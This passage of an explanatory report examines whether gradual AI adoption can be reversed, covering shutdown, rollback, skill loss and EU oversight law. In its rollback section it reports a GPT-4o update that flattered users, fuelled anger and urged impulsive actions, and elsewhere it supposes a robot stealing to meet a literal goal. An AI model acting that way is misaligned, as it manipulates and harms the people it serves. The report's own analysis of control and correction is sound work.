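# Kinds of Reversibility in Debates about Gradual AI Adoption

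## What "gradual means correctable" claims

Debates about the reversibility of artificial intelligence (AI) adoption concern what happens when a person, firm or government relies on AI and later has reason to regret it. The question matters most to people who expect AI to spread slowly. Many of them hold that slow change can be corrected because mistakes come to light one at a time and society can repair them along the way. Their critics answer that slow change can also be irreversible, as when a language dies out over a century though its speakers never decided to give it up.

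Here, an optimist holds that gradual adoption of AI leaves room for correction, and a pessimist holds that it may not. The labels cover only this question, so an optimist may still expect AI to do a good deal of harm, and a pessimist may expect it to make most people richer. The two sides may agree about the pace of change but disagree about what it implies. Part of their disagreement comes from using "reversible" in at least five senses.

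### Two views of slow change

OpenAI made the optimistic case in its 2023 plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also argued that if weaker systems were released first, society would face fewer situations where it had only one chance to get things right. But OpenAI expected even a transition that started slowly to move quickly in its final stages, and thought developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

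OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, builds this preference into a general view of how AI develops. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, rather than the single moment of transformation it once pictured. In its view, developers in such a "continuous world" make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI calls this method iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use it, adjusts, and releases the next. The post also lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible failures, so the company does not hold that every mistake can be corrected. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, has since restated the hopeful part of this view in *Our principles*, writing that the company will get some things wrong but "will learn quickly and course-correct".

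Iterative deployment depends on the size of the steps as well as their speed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the method works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them. Trager was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would differ so little. A decade with two large jumps is slow on average but offers few chances to learn.

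In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their optimism mainly on how organisations adopt technology, and much less on how developers release it. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from adoption, the decision to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where decisions have serious consequences for individuals, as in predicting crime or child maltreatment, Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations mostly still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.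 They expect AI to diffuse "over decades, not years", with people and organisations keeping control of it.

They say this could go wrong if adoption is so rapid that regulators act too late, or if harm is hard to trace to its cause, as it has been with social media. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want serious reform of institutions. In their account, slowing change gives people time to shape what the technology does, but somebody still has to use that time. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) also ties the outlook to the pace of change. It contrasts a "normal technology" future, in which society has a chance to adapt and ordinary policy tools should work, with one in which superintelligence arrives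 at unprecedented speed and typical regulation may achieve little.

The best-known pessimistic argument accepts gradual change as its premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future without a sudden takeover or any AI system scheming for power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well, it argues, because they could not run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes the more competitive choice for one role after another, these institutions need people less and have less reason to take their wishes into account. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step in this way. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit said that oil states tend to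 be authoritarian because they do not depend on most of their citizens for taxes, and that a state that ran its economy and army on AI might become authoritarian for the same reason.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become "effectively irreversible" because the pressures reinforce one another. Citizens might try to protect their place in the economy through the state. But firms that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on influencing the state and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possibility and propose ways to slow or avert it. Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow, accumulating harms seriously, including inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding. They rank these above the catastrophes that dominate discussion of AI risk, but doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence.

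### From slow adoption to a working correction

The optimists do not set their case out as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI spreads slowly, and that gives people time.
2. Given time, people notice when a use of AI does harm.
3. Having noticed, those in charge decide to change course.
4. The decision can be carried out.

When changing course means giving up a use of AI, each step depends on a different kind of reversibility, and a society can have one kind without the others.

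Time is useful only while adoption can still be reversed. The window for a given kind of reversal is the time between adoption and the point after which that reversal is out of reach. Slow adoption does not guarantee a long window, because the cost of reversal can rise while people are still deciding. That cost is the money and anything else an actor would give up by going back, whether or not going back is possible. The history of electric power supports the optimists on speed, but less so on reversibility. Factory owners adopted it slowly because they had to rebuild their factories around the new motors, and going back would have meant rebuilding again.

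Two recent models show that "irreversible" can mean different things even when the subject is only cost. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members do a task by their own skill or with AI. They tend to copy whoever is doing better, and their skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. A temporary rise in the benefit of AI, such as a spell of low prices, can leave the population relying on it after the benefit has returned to its old level, because the period of reliance has made switching back more costly. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), by contrast, switching costs are negligible. Once an AI system does a job more cheaply than a person, after accounting for risk, an organisation that minimises costs never returns the job to that person as long as human costs and institutional rules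 stay fixed. The corollary is titled "Irreversibility of Automation", but the organisation could switch back at any time. It has no financial reason to do so, though a new regulation, a rise in AI risk or better-trained staff could give it one.

Whether having time leads people to notice harm depends on recognition, the ability to tell that a use of AI does enough harm to justify reversing it. Years of experience help if the harm leaves evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually connect an accident with a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute how the products have affected users. Some losses may be pleasant while they happen. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes AI systems that shape which options people see. People still choose, and their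 decisions seem to get easier, but they never learn what the system left out.

Political feasibility matters between noticing a problem and deciding to reverse course. It depends on whether those with the authority to order a reversal can gather and keep enough support to do it, whether in a company, a hospital or a parliament. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, lists what must exist before a well-founded complaint can change practice: a route for recording evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and practical power to act on it. An advisory panel may understand a problem perfectly but change nothing if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts.

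Carrying out that decision depends on technical reversibility, which is whether the organisation can stop the system and make the earlier process work again, including the human skill that the process needs. An off switch only stops the system. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something then goes wrong there may be nobody who can fix it. Engineers also call a system reversible when a user can undo one of its actions, such as a payment or a file deletion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that kind of design for keeping control. It is useful, but an organisation could be able to undo every action and still be unable to do without the system.

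Rivals can defeat a decision that is technically easy. In a unilateral reversal one person, firm or state goes back while its rivals go on using AI. In a coordinated reversal all or most of them go back together, so that none gains by staying out. CBS News illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner would like to keep the staff but whose competitor has bought robots. Customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must follow or close. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) contains a formula for the payoff to one user of AI:

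$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

Here $n_A$ is the level of adoption, $P_A$ is the rate at which the work succeeds, $C_A$ is the effort it takes, and $r\,n_A$ is the advantage of doing what others do, which grows with their number. Widespread delegation can lower $P_A$, because errors go undetected and people lose the ability to judge the output. But a single user who quits hardly changes $n_A$, so the general decline continues and the quitter loses both the low effort and the shared advantage. A group whose members each act sensibly can therefore remain in lock-in, a state in which past choices keep an arrangement in place even though a better one was or is available. If most users quit at once, the shared advantage of using AI shrinks for everybody, so anyone who keeps using it gains less.

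The argument needs all four steps to succeed, but it is stronger than the odds of a single attempt suggest, because optimists expect repeated attempts. OpenAI's 2023 statement, for example, describes a tight feedback loop. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. A single attempt then has about a 41% chance of success, and five attempts at the same odds have about a 93% chance of at least one success. Much of the disagreement is about whether a failed attempt leaves the next one as likely to succeed. If an unnoticed error merely waits to be discovered, it does, and the 93% figure holds. If each year of delay erodes some skill, some political support and some independence from the supplier, the odds fall with each attempt and the overall chance is lower than 93%. Lambiotte's model and the feedback between money and politics in Kulveit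 and colleagues both describe how the odds could fall.

### Reversal, correction and what people want back

People can often change course without going back, though the argument so far has treated the two as the same. Reversal means ending a use of AI and restoring the earlier way of working, or one close enough to do the same job. Correction is broader and covers any change that repairs a harm, including fixes that leave the AI in place. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated high-frequency trading may have played a part. The response included new circuit breakers, which halt trading when it crosses a set threshold, but automated trading continued. The case shows that society can correct its mistakes, even though the exchanges may not have been able to go back to human traders.

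The optimists mostly promise correction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. The legal scholars from whom they take the idea stress that a resilient system adapts to change while preserving its core functions. It need not return to its earlier state. Correction is usually enough for a biased model or an insecure product, since the organisation can repair or replace the faulty part.

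Repairing AI systems may not be enough to prevent the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They object that AI takes over roles that gave people influence, which it would do even if it worked perfectly. A repair that leaves AI in all those roles doesn't resolve this objection unless people gain influence some other way. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both read the same history of successful repairs correctly and still disagree about whether it is reassuring.

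"Going back" can mean three things. People may want the former state, with the same staff, methods and relations with the public. After some years this is rarely possible, since people retire and laws change whether or not anyone adopts AI. They may settle for an equivalent state, in which different people using different methods do the job as well as before. Returning to either state would count as a reversal. Or they may be content to keep the AI, provided they remain free to choose again. *Who Can Change Course?* uses the term "retained option value" for the scope that remains for changing direction after an organisation has committed its resources. An institution that reviews a system, decides to keep it, records its reasons and safeguards, and leaves the decision open to revision has not reversed anything, but it remains just as able to do so.

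An institution can seem free to stop using an AI system when it is not. Two institutions may use the same system for ten years and look identical from outside, though one could stop within months and the other could not stop at all. Only an attempt to stop, or a rehearsal of one, would show the difference.

### A benefits agency

An invented example helps separate these questions. A public agency decides claims for disability and housing benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automation in this field ranges from nearly harmless uses, such as software that reads scanned forms, to fully automated decisions with serious consequences for claimants. Over several years, the agency moves from form-reading software to fully automated decisions.

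The agency first uses the software on scanned forms. Then the software summarises each file for the caseworker, and later it recommends a decision, which caseworkers accept more and more often. Next, the agency lets it settle simple claims alone. Eventually the AI decides almost every claim, and a small team handles appeals. No one ever proposes handing the agency's judgement to a machine, and each step is a modest purchase with a sound business case. Meanwhile, experienced caseworkers retire, and the agency closes the course that trained their successors. The finance ministry cuts the budget to match the savings, and agencies in neighbouring regions buy similar systems.

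Suppose that the system has begun to refuse valid claims from people whose illnesses come and go. The agency might correct the fault by retraining the model or by sending such claims to a person. Suppose, though, that some of its managers want to give up automated decisions altogether. They might hope to rehire the old caseworkers and reopen the old manual, or to build a new team that decides as well as the old one did. They might also want no more than a contract and a staff that would let the agency leave if it ever had to. For each of these aims, five questions arise:

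- Technical reversibility: if the agency stopped the system on a Monday, could it still decide claims properly, and who would know how?
- Cost of reversal: what would it pay for staff, training and the backlog, and what would claimants lose while they waited?
- Political feasibility: who has the authority to order the change, and would ministers, managers and voters support it for long enough to finish it?
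- Unilateral or coordinated reversal: could this agency go back while its neighbours kept their cheaper systems, or would they have to move together?
- Recognition: how would anyone inside the agency find out that the refusals were wrong, if the people refused did not appeal?

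## Switching an AI system off and restoring the old process

If the benefits agency gave up automated decisions on a Monday, its staff could face four tasks:

1. Stop the system.
2. Return to an earlier version of it.
3. Restart the process that it replaced.
4. Undo the effects that it has already had.

Not every case needs all four. If the wrong refusals began with last month's update, the agency could restore the previous version and keep automating its decisions, though it would still owe something to the people it had wrongly refused. If its managers want to stop using the system altogether, they need the old process back.

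### Stopping the system

To stop a system, someone needs access to the machines it runs on, or to the accounts and permissions it uses, and the authority to cut them off. This is easy when a single model runs on known hardware. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards against AI catastrophe could fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that an off switch is a practical safeguard in many settings. They note, however, that it assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard.

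The main difficulty is that stopping a component may not stop the process it belongs to. Several copies of a model may be running in different organisations, and other software may already be acting on their outputs. If the agency switched off its decision model, the payment software might still cancel payments because of last week's refusals, and a debt collector might keep pursuing claimants the model had flagged.

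Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six things:

$$C_{\text{int}} = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)$$

$L$ is the ability to locate the relevant process, $O$ is how well people can observe what it does, $A$ is the availability of someone with effective authority, and $I$ is the ability to isolate or interrupt the right components. $D$ is how far important functions depend on the system, and $B$ is the independent fallback capacity. Because $f$ is unspecified and none of the six variables is measured, the expression works as a checklist. It is useful mainly because it includes $D$ and $B$, which an engineer who tests only the switch would miss. The items can also conflict. Spare copies of a system keep a service going when one copy fails, but they give staff more to find and stop if the fault is in the system itself.

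### Returning to an earlier version

Returning to an earlier version of an AI system requires a stored copy of that version, machines to run it on, and data and connected software that still work with it. OpenAI had all of these in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more flattering, and it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company had expected. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April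 it started a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. OpenAI was able to do this even though 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, a figure given in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public notice of the withdrawal.

The rollback succeeded quickly, but conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI controlled the service, had kept the previous version and needed nobody else's permission. The update had been out for less than a week, so people had had little time to build other products or habits around it. People also kept using ChatGPT throughout, which makes the episode a correction in this report's terms, not a reversal. It is good evidence that a developer can undo a recent update, but only weak evidence about whether an organisation could go back to working without AI.

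The quick withdrawal also made up for a poor pre-release review. OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

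Going back gets harder as a version ages. The supplier may stop offering it, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which drew protests from users. Connected software may have changed, or the old version may contain a security hole that the new one closed. A rollback is also a change to a live system, and such changes are a common source of trouble. Tuominen (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) Supervisory Board, reports in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that changes to information technology were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported to European supervisors in 2025. Tuominen does not separate rollbacks from other changes, so the figure shows only that altering a working system carries a risk in either direction.

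A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do what OpenAI did. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can take down the page, change the licence and publish a better version, but it cannot delete the copies or change their system prompt overnight. Each holder has to choose to replace the old version, and those who want it for its fault, perhaps because it helps with something a safer version refuses, have no reason to.

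Downloadable weights have the opposite effect for the user. An agency that holds its own copy can restore last year's version whatever the supplier decides, while one that rents access can restore only what the supplier still offers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want governments to encourage open models because spreading power makes society more resilient. They concede that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, if one were ever built. Open release therefore moves control over versions from the developer to everyone who has a copy, which helps users reverse their own mistakes but makes it harder for the developer to reverse its own.

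### Restarting the old process

The agency may switch off its system without trouble and still be unable to decide a claim. It needs people who remember how, and skills fade with disuse. It also needs case files that a person can read, forms that match the current law, and a place to work. Records are easy to overlook, but the old manual is of little use if the agency has spent five years keeping its files only in a format that requires the supplier's software.

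Banks have studied this problem more closely than most organisations, though with cyberattacks and long outages in mind rather than AI. Peter Storgaard, an assistant governor of Denmark's central bank, describes the bank's December 2025 analysis of whether the financial services most critical to society could continue if a central institution or system suffered an extreme but plausible incident. The Danish financial sector was well prepared by most standards, but the bank found it needed further measures to keep customer data and basic payments available if core systems failed for a long time. The bank recommended gathering essential deposit data in a secure vault and setting up emergency platforms in the sector, so that people could still use their cards, receive salaries and transfer money, and businesses could pay their bills.

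The Danish plan covers only a short list of a bank's services. This makes it affordable and realistic, but it is a fallback rather than a reversal, which requires a way of working that does the same job. Similarly, a benefits agency might keep a small team able to make emergency payments by hand. The team could keep claimants fed while the agency rebuilt its old process, but it could not decide 10,000 disability claims.

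A fallback also has to be independent of whatever has failed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together when they share infrastructure, institutions or sources of information. Suppose the agency's emergency team checks claims with an assistant from another supplier, but both suppliers have built on the same underlying model. The team may then repeat the refusals it was meant to correct. Keeping an independent fallback costs money every year, even in years when nobody uses it.

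### Undoing what the system has done

The first three tasks concern an organisation's own machines, files and staff. Undoing past effects is harder because they involve people outside the organisation who have since acted on its decisions. The agency would first need records of each decision, the version of the system that made it and the information it used, to find the claims that went wrong. It could then pay the missing benefits with interest, but if a claimant lost a home after the refusal, the payment would not restore the tenancy. Similarly, the GPT-4o rollback changed what the model would produce next, but it could not undo impulsive decisions that users had already made with the model's encouragement.

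Digital actions can be hard to undo even when nothing physical has moved. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives several examples, including a court's sentence, a completed trade and the decision to start someone with cancer on chemotherapy. Each act may take a few keystrokes, but its consequences spread through institutions or bodies and persist.

Some acts called irreversible can be reversed, but only with great difficulty. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Its examples include the use of force, a binding legal ruling and the release of code that spreads by itself. The definition is convenient for someone designing safeguards, but it puts a death, which no amount of money can reverse, in the same class as a costly lawsuit.

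Even if irreversible effects are very rare, they become likely in a system that acts often enough. Shu and Wei give the standard formula. If each action has probability $p$ of an irreversible effect, the chance that one action has none is $1 - p$. If there are $N$ actions and they are independent, the chance that none of them has such an effect is $(1 - p)^N$. The chance of at least one is therefore:

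$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $N$ at one million, $P$ is about 63%. At 100,000 actions, $P$ is about 10%, and at three million, about 95%. An agency could truthfully report an error rate of one in a million and still be more likely than not to have done something it cannot undo.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A person who misreads two files probably does so for different reasons, but copies of one model share their flaws. Suppose that the million actions fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000 similar cases, and that the model gets all or none of the cases in each group wrong. With the same $p$, the chance of any irreversible effect drops from 63% to about 0.1%, but an error would harm 1,000 people at once. The expected number of people harmed is still one. When flaws are shared, the formula therefore overstates the chance of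 harm and understates how many people are harmed when an error occurs. A cluster of 1,000 cases may also be much harder to put right than 1,000 separate cases spread over many years.

The formula also leaves out what the same work would have led to without AI. Human caseworkers make irreversible mistakes too, and if they make more per claim than AI does, automation reduces the total for a given number of claims. Shu and Wei expect the number of actions to grow because AI makes each one so cheap. They also assume that the average $p$ never falls below some fixed level, which an optimist can dispute. When $p$ is small, the risk depends roughly on the product of $p$ and $N$, so developers who halved the error rate each time use doubled would hold the risk steady. They could learn how to do so from mistakes that did no lasting damage, whereas lessons from an irreversible mistake may prevent only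 later ones.

Because the effects are so hard to undo, most proposals focus on preventing them. Shu and Wei would give AI systems no authority to carry out irreversible decisions without human approval. They expect organisations to resent this, since every review adds cost and delay. Li draws on an older idea from environmental economics. When a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain, waiting has value because new information may arrive while both options are still open. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value tend to neglect this and commit too early. This is a fair criticism of systems that treat each decision as a single calculation, but a system that planned for later decisions could include the value of waiting if its designers gave it the means.

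Either idea suggests that the benefits agency could let the software approve claims alone but have a caseworker review every refusal, because the agency can recover an overpayment more easily than a claimant can recover a lost home. This would bring back some of the staff the agency had hoped to do without.

### What "immediate shutdown and redesign" assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor give a much simpler picture of what happens when a system misbehaves. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, which they write "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". They are replying to the fear that a powerful AI might pursue a badly worded goal to disaster. They argue that a system has to prove itself on less important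 decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and that one without common sense would fail early.

When a single product fails visibly, switching it off and returning to the old process is probably easy. If a shopping robot steals, its owner can easily see the theft, identify the machine, switch it off and walk to the shop instead. The GPT-4o episode supports this view of shutdown, since the update was withdrawn within days. It gives less support for relying on early tests, because the update had passed them.

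Sienicki and Sienicki describe how switching off an AI process may cause substantial disruption once finance, medicine or logistics relies on it. An organisation can then face strong pressure to keep the process running even though it is able to stop it. It may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines but find both harder to use each year, because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed transitions would all make the process easier to stop.

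The two accounts are compatible because they concern different moments. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a fault that appears before anyone depends on the system, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe one that appears afterwards. In practice, they differ over how often serious faults stay hidden during the early, low-stakes period. The agency's model could have passed every trial on ordinary claims and failed only with people whose illnesses come and go, who were too few in the trials for anyone to notice the errors. By the time anyone saw the pattern, the caseworkers would have left. Neither work shows how common this is. The robot is a thought experiment, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer a conceptual analysis without a measured case of an organisation that wanted to stop and could not.

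### Legal duties to stop or leave

European law already contains duties of this kind, though the one written for AI does not yet apply. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

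These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and the European Union judged that keeping the date would raise costs without good reason. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

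Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the European Union excludes high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits agency's software counts as high-risk, its supplier and the agency could have until then to comply.

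Even when it applies, Article 14 will mainly help with stopping a system and overriding particular decisions. It does not require anyone to keep the earlier process in working order, so an agency could be able to stop its system but have nobody to take over the work.

Financial firms have a duty that comes closer to this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies from 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), covers technology that banks and insurers buy from outside suppliers, which can include AI services. If such a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy. Under the provision, as given in myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*, firms must plan for a supplier's failure, a decline in quality, a disruption to business and the end of the contract. According to a summary by the vendor Orbiq, they must also document the plans, test them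 sufficiently, review them periodically and identify alternatives, and leaving must not harm clients.

DORA also requires supervisors to assess whether critical suppliers let customers move data and applications elsewhere, so that customers can use their right to end a contract. Supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information or does not submit to an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. They can also issue recommendations on portability, but these fines do not cover a refusal to follow them. The ECB has added guidance on exit strategies for cloud services, but the guidance is not legally binding, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services* (2025).

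Compliance is uneven so far. Tuominen reported in March 2026 that some banks were behind in renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for continuity. Cloud services had grown from about 4% of banks' technology budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, and supervision of 19 critical suppliers had been fully running only since January. The most important banks must also let hired hackers attack their live systems at least once every three years. A bank would learn more from a similar live test of leaving a supplier than from a document.

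A bank can satisfy the exit rule, however, even if it cannot operate without AI. It can move its credit decisions from one company's model to another's, which protects it if a vendor goes bankrupt or proves unreliable. But if the problem is letting any model make those decisions, changing vendors does not help, and the bank needs lending officers.

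## Recovering skills that people have stopped using

The bank's lending officers and the benefits agency's caseworkers may have left or fallen out of practice, and their successors may never have learned the work. How quickly the agency could recover depends on which of these has happened. Someone who decided claims for fifteen years and then spent three years approving the software's recommendations may need only a period of supervised work. If the agency stopped training newcomers and its experienced staff retired, it needs teachers to train people from the beginning. Suppose, with invented figures, that it wants 200 caseworkers, and that each experienced one can train four newcomers every two years, who can then train others. If 50 experienced caseworkers remain, the agency will have 250 after two years. If ten remain, it will need four years to reach that number, and if two remain, it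 will need six. If none remain, it can't start until it finds teachers elsewhere.

Some of what caseworkers knew was never in the manual. They may have learned that one clinic's reports always understate pain, or that a certain gap in a work history usually means a stay in hospital. If nobody wrote this down and everyone who knew it has left, new staff will have to rediscover it, partly by making mistakes. Old case files would help if they recorded reasons as well as decisions.

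Studies of AI and skill have mostly followed individuals for weeks or months. They provide some evidence about experts who are out of practice and about newcomers, but almost none about unwritten knowledge.

### Experienced doctors with the software off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The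 fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did nearly half of their 1,382 later examinations unaided. After three months of this, they were hardly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and less focused on the days without it. If so, their attention had lapsed, and it might return sooner than a forgotten skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, describes a related possibility, "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust a tool to spot growths may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and judging what they find.

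The fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection fell most at the centres that had started highest, as it would if their earlier figures had been partly luck. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that a change in patients or workload lowered both rates. In their reply to the letters, the researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

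They also could not tell whether the loss would last, because the centres never withdrew the software for good. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that did withdraw it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no better than their starting rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Neither group had measurably gained or lost skill.

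Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial fits that idea but does not show a recovery, since nobody measured how the doctors performed unaided during the AI period. The doctors' skill may have dipped and returned, or never dipped. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, so they may not have relied on it much. The result is also imprecise, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Most of the doctors did only about 70 to 310 examinations with AI, too few to tell us much about the effect of ten years of reliance.

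There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

### Pupils and students who learn with AI

Newcomers have no skill to lose, but they may fail to acquire one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to The Hechinger Report, each class was randomly assigned to practise with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version of it, or with neither. In each of four 90-minute sessions on different topics, teachers reviewed a lesson, and pupils practised problems and then took a test.

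During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the test without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The researchers said these pupils had used it as a "crutch". The tutor's instructions, which were meant to protect learning, largely removed the harm. Pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

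Classes were assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But the pupils took the test straight after practice, and it measured what they had failed to learn. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a week of ordinary lessons.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) did test people again later, and their result suggests the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of them did. In a test immediately afterwards, without AI, the half allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, again without AI,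 they were still 5.1 points ahead.

How students used AI seems to have mattered. Nearly half of users had it explain things, and about a third had it do the work. Those who had it do the work handed in much better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later when they wrote alone. This comparison is weaker than the main one because students chose how to use the tool.

The two experiments' results conflict less than they first appear to. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 13 randomised experiments and found that learning often suffered where AI could do the practice for the learner and improved where it acted as a coach. They also warn that their laboratory held study time constant, whereas many students outside it use AI to finish sooner and may learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute. Neither experiment followed anybody for longer than a school term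 or began with people who were already good at the task.

The worry for a profession is that beginners who let AI do their practice will not become the experts who could teach the next generation. Firms may make this more likely by cutting training once AI does the work that beginners used to learn from.

### A model of decay and relearning

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work out where such losses lead over a longer period. Their model, from March 2026, tracks human capability $H$, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and delegation $D$, the share of tasks that people hand to AI:

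$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha\,(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

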